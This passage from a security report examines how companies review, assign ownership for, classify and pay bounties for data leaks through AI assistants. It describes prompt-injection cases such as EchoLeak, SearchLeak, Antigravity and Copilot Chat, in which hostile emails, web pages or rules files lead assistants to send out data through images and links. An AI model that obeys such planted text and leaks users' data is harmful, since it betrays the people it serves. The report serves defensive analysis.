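| Matching inputs to exits | ATLAS, the lethal trifecta, Microsoft's threat modelling | Which pairs the code blocks |
| Testing and fixing the application | ASVS, AISVS, AppSec Labs' test format | What the stub should return |
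| Measuring the model | MITRE's playbooks, Van Tuyl's advice on retries | The number of trials and the acceptable success rate |
| Logging | OWASP's *Input threats*, AISVS | How long to keep private data, and who may see it |
| Reviewing again | Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 | Which changes require which tests |

### Whether reviews reduce incidents

None of this guidance comes with evidence that companies that follow it have fewer leaks. The closest thing is testimony from the consultancy Blueinfy, whose *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that sending clients a questionnaire based on AISVS early in a project improves discussions and leads to fewer redesigns. Blueinfy gives no figures and no comparison with projects that didn't use the questionnaire, and it has a commercial interest in such reviews.

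OWASP's analysis of 6,639 incidents also leaves the question open, because it doesn't compare reviewed products with unreviewed ones and doesn't count attacks that good defences stopped.

Microsoft's history with Copilot is also hard to interpret. The company had a large AI red team and an established development process, yet outside researchers kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot. This shows that a well-resourced company can miss serious leaks, but nobody knows how many others Microsoft's reviews caught before release.

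A company with many AI features could test whether joint reviews reduce leaks by introducing the reviews in stages, in random order. It would need the same logging on every feature from the start, and could then compare the number of leaks in reviewed features with the number in those still waiting. Comparing companies that review their AI features with those that don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, and the reviewing companies' better logs may reveal leaks that the others never notice.

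## Which team is responsible for which part?

Companies divide the work of a joint review in different ways. NVIDIA has described a single combined team. Microsoft has a central AI red team, which tests products that other teams build and fix. GitLab sends AI features to its ordinary product security teams and is adding AI specialists to those teams. The table summarizes the companies' own accounts.

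| | NVIDIA | Microsoft | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the design | The combined team | Product and security teams, with human reviews mainly for the most critical products | Application security, or security architects for large projects |
| Who tests | The combined team | The AI red team, in addition to the product's usual security tests | Application security |
| Who fixes | Not stated | The product team | Engineers, with application security helping to assess the fix |
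| Who can stop a release | Not stated, although blocking a release is an option | Not stated | Nobody in security, under the current process |
| What can fall between teams | Logs kept by whoever runs the model | Attacks that pass from one product to another | Small changes to existing AI features |

### NVIDIA's combined team

A slide in Harang's 2024 talk presents NVIDIA's AI red team and the product security staff who work on AI as "One team" of 12 people. One of them, Kai Greshake, wrote the layered prompt that got past a topic check and ran commands on the application's machine. If NVIDIA had split this work between separate teams, a model tester might have reported only that the topic check could fail, and a code reviewer might have assumed the check worked.

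The short-term remedy for that flaw was to block the release, but the talk doesn't say who at NVIDIA can order this or whether a product manager can overrule it. It also doesn't say who writes the fixes, although Harang describes helping to test and secure dozens of systems. People who help design a fix and then test it may overlook the same thing twice, so a company where one team does both has more reason to hire outside testers.

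Harang also gives an example of a leak that such a team could easily miss. An employee keeps notes about job candidates on a laptop and builds a small RAG application to summarise the notes with a cloud-hosted model. The summaries are fine, but the model service logs every prompt, including long passages from the notes. The employee wasn't thinking about logs, and the people who run the service didn't expect to receive interview notes.

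### Microsoft's central red team

Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The red team therefore has no fix of its own to defend, but it depends on the product team to repair the underlying fault, not just the reported example. With the Phi-3 language models, Microsoft handled this by repeating the cycle of attack and repair.

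The red team's founder wrote in an SC Media column that the team had tested every flagship Copilot, generally before customers received it. The team can't give every AI feature that much attention. It averaged a little over 20 operations a year from 2021 to October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the growing number of AI products made fully manual testing impractical. Other features depend more on Microsoft's general development process. Microsoft combines automated controls with human reviews and advises companies to focus the human reviews on their most critical assets first. An AI specialist may therefore never review an AI feature in a minor product.

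Attacks that cross from one product to another are a harder problem. In SearchLeak, the data passed through both Copilot and Bing. Reviewers of each product could approve their own part and miss the leak, because Copilot's reviewer could see Bing as a trusted Microsoft service and Bing's reviewer could see an image search that worked as intended.

The way an answer appears on the page can also go unreviewed. Microsoft says AI risks often originate in the user experience and business processes, which its secure development process used to leave to usability and business risk experts. The company now wants these experts to work with security engineers, but it didn't say in its February 2026 post who decides when they disagree.

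### GitLab's reviewers and AI specialists

GitLab uses the name "AI Security" for two different things, one of which is a function within its security organisation. *AI Security*, a job description, says the function's director reports to the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of the company's security. The function's duties include researching prompt injection, monitoring for attacks and working with product security. The description doesn't state the team's size or mention any power over releases.

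The other is a group that GitLab created in its 2026 reorganisation. According to GitLab's *Security Factory Stage*, it belongs to product engineering, in a division that builds tools for finding and fixing security problems in customers' code. In August, GitLab's *AI Security* (2026) gave the group's mission as securing "the AI working environment from endpoint to model". At that point the group had no manager, and the page described no role in reviewing GitLab's own features.

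GitLab's *Product Security* directs anyone building "features or AI capabilities" to application security and to a department called Security Platforms and Architecture. That department's February 2026 charter, *Security Platforms & Architecture*, makes application security responsible for feature reviews and final reviews before release, and security architects responsible for large or strategic designs. It also lists AI security as a key risk and sets out a plan to merge application security, architecture and security research into one team, which would bring GitLab closer to NVIDIA's arrangement. The department also includes AI specialists, judging by GitLab's job advertisement for a *Senior AI Product Security Researcher*.

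Engineers and the application security team assess fixes together. According to GitLab's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT)*, an incident response team also checks that vulnerability fixes are complete and hard to bypass, and searches the code for similar flaws.

None of these teams has to approve a feature before release. GitLab calls its reviews "guardrails instead of a gate" and lets developers continue while a review is under way. This keeps development fast and may be acceptable when engineers can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. But if a flaw lets a stranger take customers' addresses through an image, the stranger may have them before the reviewers finish.

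GitLab's draft proposal *Update product development flow and associate security handbook page* would require a security review before general release, and only the company's top executives could grant exceptions. It also proposes the useful rule that a feature should not ship with a flaw that would need an urgent patch after release. GitLab's handbook still describes security reviews as non-blocking.

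Another draft, GitLab's *Security Review Framework*, would use questionnaires to decide which features need a review. Developers would first answer 12 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as personal data, login systems and cloud infrastructure, and the framework would then score the risk. None of the questions covers whether a language model reads untrusted text, calls tools or writes what a page displays.

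Suppose the fictional shop used this system, first for its new support assistant and later for a change that let the assistant's answers include images:

| What the framework scores | New assistant | Later change to show images |
|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 4 | 1, because it only affects the display |
| Number of people who can use it | 2 | 2 |
| Change to the architecture | 3 | 1 |
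| New feature or improvement | 3 | 2 |
| Publicity at launch | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12, high risk | 6, low risk |

Security staff would do a threat model, a code review and a penetration test for the new assistant. The display change would get only automated scans and a self-assessment by the product team, although it opens the kind of route through which data leaked from Copilot. The draft describes a score of up to five points for past security problems but omits it from the formula. Even with all five points, the change would score 11, and the product team would still check it alone. Adding a question about whether a model can influence links, images or outgoing requests would fill this gap.

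### What surveys say about ownership

The practices of three technology companies can't show how most organisations divide the work. Surveys cover more organisations, but their results conflict, and companies that sell security or AI products paid for the surveys.

Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) presents AI security vendor Acuvity's survey of 275 executives, of whom 14.5 percent said the CISO or security organisation was primarily responsible for AI security. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that security teams lead AI protection in 53 percent of organisations.

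| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acuvity, 2025 | 275 executives at companies with at least 500 employees | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" | Chief information officer or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure or operations 15%, CISO or security 14.5%, chief technology officer or engineering 12.3%, shared 10.1% | Acuvity |
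| Cloud Security Alliance, summer 2025 | 300 IT and security professionals | Which team leads AI protection (exact wording not given) | Security teams 53% | Google |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT leaders | Whether teams debate who should control AI security (exact wording not given) | 76% | HiddenLayer |
| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Whether there is internal conflict over who owns AI security controls (exact wording not given) | 73% | HiddenLayer |

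The choice of respondents may explain part of the gap between 14.5 and 53 percent. The executives Acuvity surveyed included chief information officers and chief data officers, while the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed IT and security professionals, who may see more of the security team's work. The surveys also asked different questions. A security team can lead the daily work of protection while the chief information officer has primary responsibility for it.

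The often-repeated claim that 73 percent of organisations report internal conflict over AI security comes from HiddenLayer (2026), a vendor of AI security products. Its press release gives a sample of 250, but the landing page for the same report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions research from more than 500 security professionals. Without the wording of the survey question, we cannot tell whether "conflict" meant a serious dispute or an ordinary discussion about whose budget should cover the work.

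HiddenLayer reported 76 percent the year before. Its press release is dated March 2024 but appears to be from March 2025, since it covers breaches in all of 2024. The drop from 76 to 73 percent is not evidence that disagreements are becoming less common, because even random samples of 250 would each have a margin of error of about five points, and the published descriptions of the two questions differ. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey also has a 73 percent figure, but it is for respondents who were neutral or lacked confidence in their organisation's ability to carry out a security strategy.

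None of the published results shows who reviews an AI feature before release. "AI security" can also mean stopping employees from pasting company secrets into ChatGPT, which Acuvity's survey covers at length and an IT department might reasonably handle. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about who reviews products, but they suggest that organisations have no standard arrangement.

### Who should lead the review?

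The argument for assigning the review to application security is that its reviewers already know the components through which data leaks. Bozdemir, in *The AI Security Playbook*, argues that their expertise transfers directly and pairs each of OWASP's ten AI risks from 2025 with a traditional flaw. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which sells security testing. Independent support comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found in Microsoft's operations that simple handwritten attacks often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internal values, and sometimes better. A tester can therefore do useful work without a background in machine learning.

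The best reply is that familiar names can mislead reviewers. Bozdemir calls prompt injection "the new SQL Injection", the comparison David C warns about. A reviewer who took that comparison literally might look for one fix, find an injection filter and approve the feature. GitLab's draft questions show how a process designed for ordinary software can also omit the model altogether.

AI specialists know more about how a particular model can fail. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models are often better at understanding instructions disguised in base64, which encodes data as letters and numbers. A tester who doesn't know this may waste time trying such instructions on a small model, or miss a real weakness in a large model by leaving them out. Specialists are also more likely to know how many trials a result needs and when to repeat them.

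However, there are few specialists and many features. OffSec's *Who Secures AI When It Touches Every Security Team?* (2026) argues that a small group can't make every design decision, investigate every alert and support every incident. OffSec sells security training, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the limited capacity of Microsoft's red team also supports it. Specialists who test only the model would also miss ordinary software flaws.

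OffSec recommends that every security team learn enough about AI to do its own part, because an attack can pass through several teams' work. But each team may assume another has checked the difficult part. A company can reduce this risk by sharing the work but making one person accountable for each way data can leak.

For most AI features, application security should lead the review and bring in AI specialists to measure the model. Application security can check limits on recipients, records and network destinations without waiting for a specialist. AI specialists should lead when the main risk is the model's decision, as with a model that checks identity documents.

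### Dividing the work with a model provider

A company that uses someone else's model also has to divide responsibility with the provider. Bozdemir compares this to cloud computing, where the provider protects the service and customers are responsible for how they use it. The division depends on whether the company rents a model to build its own feature or buys a finished assistant:

| Part | Rented model | Finished assistant |
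|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider hosts and protects it | The supplier operates and protects it |
| Page that displays the answer | The company builds it | The supplier builds it |
| Connectors and tools | The company builds them and limits their permissions | The supplier builds them, and the company chooses which to connect and what they may read |
| User permissions | The company sets and enforces them | The company sets them with the supplier's controls |
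| Logs | The company logs its application, and the provider may log what it receives | The supplier offers logging, and the company turns on auditing and sets how long to keep the data |

Bozdemir's lists don't mention the page that displays the answer, although several leaks depended on it. The table assigns that page to whoever writes its code. With a rented model, the provider never sees the page, so it can't know whether the page loads images from anywhere on the internet. With a finished assistant, the customer usually can't change the page. Microsoft's customers couldn't remove Bing from Copilot's list of permitted image hosts and had to wait for Microsoft to act.

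Some parts require action from both the customer and the supplier. With Rovo, for example, the customer was responsible for turning off web search, but only Atlassian could make that setting cover the tool that opened the attacker's address. Bozdemir advises customers to test finished assistants regularly for leaks. They may need the supplier's permission for these tests, so it is worth including that permission in the contract.

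Tools that run on the provider's servers also change who is responsible for what. If the fictional shop used its model vendor's code sandbox, the vendor would control the sandbox's network, and the shop could decide only whether to use the sandbox and what data to put in it. When ChatGPT's sandbox leaked data through domain-name lookups, only OpenAI could fix the leak.

Microsoft's early work with OpenAI's models shows how a company can build on another company's model without relying entirely on that company's tests. Responsible-AI experts tested GPT-4 by itself before Microsoft developed Bing Chat. Microsoft says dozens of security and responsible-AI experts then spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks in the chatbot before its release in February 2023, in addition to the product team's usual security work.

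The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft says established its processes in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold triggered a review before its release. Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying that it separately evaluated models "as deployed in a product". Most companies can't join a provider's safety board, but they can evaluate models in their own products.

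The customer and the provider need a written agreement about logs because the provider may keep a copy of everything the application sends. Harang ranks the possible terms. The best contract forbids the provider from logging prompts or answers. The next best lets the customer opt out permanently and limits who can read the logs and for what purpose. Opting out of each request separately is weaker, because a developer can forget. The worst contract puts no limits on what the provider can do with the data.

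Harang also thinks a company that runs its own model should ideally not log prompts or answers, but anyone investigating a leak needs those logs. The company has to choose, and if nobody is responsible for the choice, the software's default settings will determine what is logged.

### Responsibility for the support assistant

The fictional shop rents its model, so it is responsible for most of the ways data can leave. Its support-tools team builds the assistant, its web team runs the chat page, and its staff-email team sends the evening summary. The shop also has application security reviewers and one AI specialist. The accountable owner of each exit must get any leak fixed or formally accept the risk.

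| Exit | Accountable owner | Who checks it | What the shop can't fully control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or link on the chat page | Web team lead | Application security | Whether a worker clicks a permitted link |
| Image or link in the evening summary | Staff-email team lead | Application security | How each worker's mail program loads images |
| Email to a customer | Support-tools team lead | Application security for the limits on data and recipients, and the AI specialist for the model's resistance | How often a hostile ticket changes a draft |
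| Web tool | Support-tools team lead | Application security | The websites it visits |
| Data sent to the model vendor | Privacy officer | Application security for the data sent, and a lawyer for the contract | Whether the vendor follows the contract |
| Stored conversations | Head of security operations | Application security | What private details customers write in their tickets |
| Visible ticket changes that could reveal a secret | Support-tools team lead | Application security | What an outsider can infer from timing |

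Most owners are not security staff, because an owner must be able to change the part of the application where data can leave. For example, application security can find an unsafe image on the chat page, but the web team controls the code and can remove the image. Application security then checks the fix, because the web team should not be the only one to test it.

The owner remains accountable even when the flaw is in someone else's software. If the shop's picture host started to act as a relay, the web team lead would not have to wait for the host's developers. The team could stop loading its pictures the same day, though workers would have to do without them for a while. Under this rule, the owner of Copilot's answer page would have been accountable for the leak through Bing, even though another team ran Bing.

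The order lookup and the document search determine what data can reach every exit, though they aren't exits themselves. The support-tools team lead owns both and has to tell the other owners before giving either one access to more data. Otherwise, the web team might accept a small risk from links when the assistant can read only one customer's orders, and never learn that it can now read every customer's. The lead also chooses the model version, but only after the AI specialist has repeated the injection tests.

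The shop also has to decide who can stop a release. It could give that power to application security and the owner of any exit, and let only a named executive overrule them, in writing. The test from GitLab's draft would help them decide when to stop a release. An image that sends customers' addresses to a stranger would need an urgent patch, so it should stop the release. If a hostile ticket occasionally makes a summary misleading but sends no data out, the support-tools team lead could accept that risk, as long as workers read the original ticket before they approve a refund.

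## When does a leak through an AI feature count as a vulnerability?

A company can treat a reported leak as a security vulnerability, a safety problem or expected behaviour. The label affects which team gets the report. OpenAI (2026) runs separate bounty programmes for security and safety, and its staff may move a report from one to the other.

Classifying a leak as a vulnerability can also determine whether anyone has to act on it. Google turned down a report about its Gemini assistant, explaining that filing a security bug imposes "monitoring and escalation processes" on the product team and that this risk was too small to justify them. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* reproduces the reply.

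A vulnerability may also get a CVE identifier, a public number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Companies can join the CVE Program as numbering authorities, and the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give each authority the first opportunity to number flaws within its scope. The company whose product leaks may therefore be the first to judge whether the leak counts as a vulnerability. Its decision usually also determines whether the finder is paid.

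### Microsoft's AI bug bar

In August 2023, Microsoft added AI flaws to its bug bar, a list that assigns severities to types of flaw (Microsoft, 2023). Under the bug bar, a prompt injection is a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. Microsoft argues that influencing a model's output isn't enough to count as a vulnerability, because developers put text into the input for that purpose.

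These are the relevant entries in the current list from Microsoft, with examples from the fictional shop:

| What the attacker achieves | Microsoft's severity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions as that user, with no user interaction | Critical | An image in an answer sends out a customer's address |
| The same, but the user has to click | Important | A worker clicks a link that carries the address |
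| Influences the model's output | None given | A ticket makes a summary misleading |
| Extracts another user's confidential input | Important | An outsider gets the assistant to repeat a worker's question |
| Extracts the system prompt (the developers' standing instructions) | Not a vulnerability | A customer obtains the assistant's instructions |

Harmful content has a separate list, which has no severities and only says whether Microsoft will investigate.

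Microsoft uses the severities as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. SearchLeak needed one click, which corresponds to "Important" in this table, but Microsoft rated it critical.

Companies disagree about whether a leaked system prompt counts as a vulnerability. According to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, the engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, one of which exposed the system prompt, and Microsoft said none of them qualified. The security company Mindgard considers system prompts sensitive because they reveal how a product uses its tools and permissions. In Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025), one sentence from a system prompt helped the researchers write their attack. Google (2023) accepted such reports only if the prompt contained sensitive information. That seems the better rule, because exposing a prompt that contains a password leaks the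 password, but if a prompt would only help an attacker plan, the application should not rely on its secrecy to protect data.

### Should a model have its own CVE?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, argues that identifiers should almost always go to the software around a model. NVIDIA proposes two questions for anyone who wants to give a model a CVE:

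1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks that when an AI feature leaks data, the vulnerability is nearly always in the surrounding application rather than the model. It compares the model to a database in a blind SQL injection, where an attacker extracts data one bit at a time through carefully chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker's queries through. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model whose training data someone deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor, because users can identify that particular file and stop using it.

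A leak like EchoLeak needs both a model that an email can persuade and a page that loads the attacker's image. It is more useful to assign the vulnerability to the page, which has a specific fault that a developer can fix and a tester can check. Whether the model failed is debatable, because it obeyed a stranger's email but also did what models do with text. Many models can be persuaded this way, so a CVE for one of them would mislead people into thinking the others were safe. Microsoft's identifier for EchoLeak accordingly names the application, Copilot.

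One weakness in NVIDIA's argument is that models differ far more than its second question implies. In the TicketOracle experiment, the same insecure application leaked data with one model but not with another. A company choosing between the two models would want to know this, although a measured success rate would be more informative than an identifier.

The comparison with SQL also works only for harms that application code can block. If the harm is a misleading summary, the only fix may be to change the model's behaviour.

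A CVE identifier can also be useful when users have nothing to fix. Customers didn't have to install anything when Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, but they still learned from the CVE that their data had been at risk.

For a leak that needs both parts, the shop could keep two records. One would describe the page's fault and give it an owner and a deadline. The other would track how often hostile tickets succeed, which the AI specialist would measure again after each model change. Fixing the page would close the first record but not the second, since the same ticket might leak data by another route.

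The CVE Program has moved towards NVIDIA's position but has not settled every case. In January 2025, its AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on when to assign identifiers (CVE Program, 2025). By October, the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). Members still wanted clearer guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

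*No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security vendor Zafran, describes one of the group's early distinctions. An injection that only gets past a detector generally doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier, but one that exposes personal data can. Under that test, EchoLeak would have received an identifier for stealing the data but not for evading Microsoft's injection classifier.

Chains of flaws are still hard to classify. At a CVE forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE records should show how flaws combine, because each may look minor alone. The CVE Program (2026) reported no clear consensus on the scope of wider changes.

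### Copilot Chat and Gemini

In October 2025, the security company Checkmarx reported a data leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Checkmarx demonstrated it by taking an API key from a developer's environment and sending it to an outside server in an image address. Checkmarx says the attacker only needs the agent to read a hostile online source, such as an article, but concedes that arranging this can be complicated.

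Microsoft closed the report after 20 days without a fix. It gave several reasons:

- The attack needed multiple actions by the user that were not part of the default setup.
- It did not work reliably in different environments.
- The product displayed warnings.
- Developers are expected to review and trust the code they choose to run.

Microsoft did pass the report to its engineers so they could look for ways to make the behaviour clearer to users. Checkmarx's account doesn't mention a later fix.

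The two companies therefore disagreed more about the facts than about the rule. If the leak needed no user interaction, it would match the "Critical" entry in the bug bar. Checkmarx gives neither a success rate nor the number of steps a user must take, so its account doesn't show whether the leak meets that condition. Microsoft's last reason is the weakest, because a developer who trusts a project's code hasn't necessarily agreed to trust an article that the assistant reads.

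Checkmarx also reported that Gemini could put private data in a clickable link. Google closed the report in four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Gemini already blocked outside images and removed links to known malicious sites, but an attacker can get around the link filter by registering a new domain. Checkmarx found Google's answer acceptable as long as users are warned. Microsoft's bug bar rates a leak of another user's data that needs a click as "Important", so Microsoft could accept the same report that Google closed.

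### Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a programming tool with an AI agent, on 18 November 2025. Within days, several researchers reported ways to make it leak data or run an attacker's code. One of them, p1njc70r, showed that it leaked data through images and said Google had "flagged my report as intended behavior" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*).

Mindgard reported a different flaw, in which a malicious project could plant a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled it. Google closed the report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but wrote that it already knew about the issue. These are different reasons for closing a report, since intended behaviour needs no repair but a known issue may be a real flaw that somebody else reported first.

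Google's message pointed to a public page of known issues that listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection. Mindgard replied that its attack was neither, because Antigravity was obeying a project's rules file as designed, and the attack worked even with automatic commands turned off. Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November it changed the page to describe data theft through "multiple vectors" rather than just Markdown. After Mindgard published its account that day, Google told Mindgard that it had filed a bug with the product team, though its first assessment was that the flaw didn't merit a reward.

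Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, by Rehberger, notes that Google's page acknowledged the broader problem and said a team was working on fixes. But the page covered such a broad category that it could discourage reports of flaws that were easy to fix. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that Antigravity's default list of permitted websites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Removing that entry would have blocked the attack PromptArmor described. PromptArmor didn't report the attack privately because Google had already said it knew about data theft.

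Google later accepted at least one related report, from Pillar Security, which found a way to run code in Antigravity's Secure Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent. CyberScoop reported that Google fixed the flaw and paid a bounty. The known-issues page had invited reports of commands that ran while automatic execution was off, and *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) still cited that invitation in March 2026. Google seems more willing to accept a flaw that defeats a protective setting than one that works under the default settings, although more people use the defaults.

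The image leak was still there in June 2026. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) used it to steal an API key. Antigravity asked the user for approval first, but described the step as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination. Such an approval prompt undermines the argument that these leaks are acceptable because a person remains in control.

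### What the bug bounties cover

Bug-bounty rules show how companies classify leaks in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* says Google's AI programme covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is integral. Anthropic's main rules, revised in May 2026, are separate from its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers jailbreaks. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, applies to the consumer version of Copilot.

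| Company | Security | Safety or abuse | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Data theft and unauthorised actions through a model | One panel considers both security and abuse awards | Issues Google already knows about; jailbreaks in the user's own session, under the 2023 rules |
| OpenAI | Access to data or features beyond a user's permissions | Prompt injection by a third party that causes harm or leaks data, if it works at least half the time | Jailbreaks and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm |
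| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, for biological threats | Model content and responses, from the main programme |
| Microsoft | Flaws rated at least Moderate, including prompt injection that affects another user | Harmful content, reported through the same portal as "AI derived harm" | Injections that affect only the attacker; system-prompt leaks; content issues, from the bounty |

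Anthropic's main rules don't mention prompt injection. Someone reporting a leak would have to show that it is a flaw in code, because Anthropic could otherwise treat it as a matter of model responses. Google's panel, by contrast, issues the highest reward available under either the security or the abuse table, according to SecurityWeek, so the person reporting the leak doesn't lose money by choosing the wrong label.

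OpenAI's 50 percent threshold makes reports easier to reproduce, but it's a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10 percent of the time falls well below it, yet an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each success can leak a customer's records, the company should want such attacks reported.

Microsoft pays researchers more when they trace a leak to the application. A complete report of a critical flaw earns $8,000 for inference manipulation (which includes prompt injection), $12,000 for information disclosure and $20,000 for server-side request forgery. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher who shows that a server fetched the attacker's address could earn two and a half times as much as one who shows only that the model followed the attacker's instructions.

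Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But OpenAI's safety programme covers OpenAI's own products, so a researcher who shows only that the model inside Copilot can be manipulated might find that neither company will accept the report.

### Does fixing each report remove the class of flaw?

Even when a company accepts a leak as a vulnerability, the repair can take months:

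| Leak | Reported | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Fixed in May 2025 | About four months |
| RovoBlast | 4 November 2025 | Fixed on 8 July 2026 | 246 days |
| HuggingChat image leak | 1 December 2025 | Published without a reply from Hugging Face | Not known |
| Antigravity's Secure Mode | 6 January 2026 | Fixed on 28 February 2026 | 53 days |
| PromptArmor's attack on Rovo | 23 May 2026 | Unfixed when published on 5 August | At least 74 days |
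| Bing relay in ReLeak | By 20 August 2026 | Fixed on 15 November 2026 | At least 87 days |

The HuggingChat case comes from PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*. Researchers chose to publicise these cases, and flaws that companies fixed quickly and quietly would not appear here, so averaging them would reveal little about the industry.

Microsoft looks for variants after each report, but Copilot still leaked data through images again. Attacks through malicious links have also recurred. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes a one-click attack on the consumer Copilot, and SearchLeak and CoSnitch also began with a link. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes CoSnitch. PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday (CVE-2026-26129, CVE-2026-26164, CVE-2026-33111)* covers three more disclosures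 from May 2026.

Some of this repetition reflects attention. Copilot is a valuable target, and researchers who have broken it once know where to look next.

A company can completely block one route for leaking data even if attackers can still persuade the model to leak it. Gemini, for example, doesn't display outside images, so when Checkmarx tested it, the testers had to use links instead, which a user must click. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* argues that each new guardrail "addresses a symptom, not the disease", which is true in the sense that the model can still be persuaded.

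Yet a month later Google released Antigravity, which did load outside images. Antigravity was based on code licensed from Windsurf, another company's programming tool, and Rehberger had reported the same image leak to Windsurf in May 2025. Google shipped the flaw even though it already had a working fix in another product. The leak was still present in June 2026, 13 months after that first report.

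Researchers at Noma Security leaked data from Salesforce's AI agent through an image on a domain that Salesforce still permitted, although the domain's registration had expired and the researchers had bought it. According to Willison, Salesforce corrected its list of permitted domains and then added a separate control to stop the agent from generating links to untrusted domains. Correcting the list closed the reported route, and the new control went further by covering domains that nobody has reported.

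Companies may reject individual reports of a flaw, or decline to pay for them, while they work on a fix for the whole class. Anthropic is preparing a general fix for flaws that bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming agent, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covers them. Microsoft may decline to pay for reports in categories where it is investigating broad mitigations. Both policies avoid repeated payments for one underlying fault, but they also give researchers less reason to look for variants that the general fix might miss.

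A company could reduce that risk by describing each known issue narrowly, with the affected component and a repair date. It could also keep paying for any variant that gets past a finished fix. Under such rules, PromptArmor would have had a reason to report the webhook.site entry even though Google had already acknowledged data theft in general.
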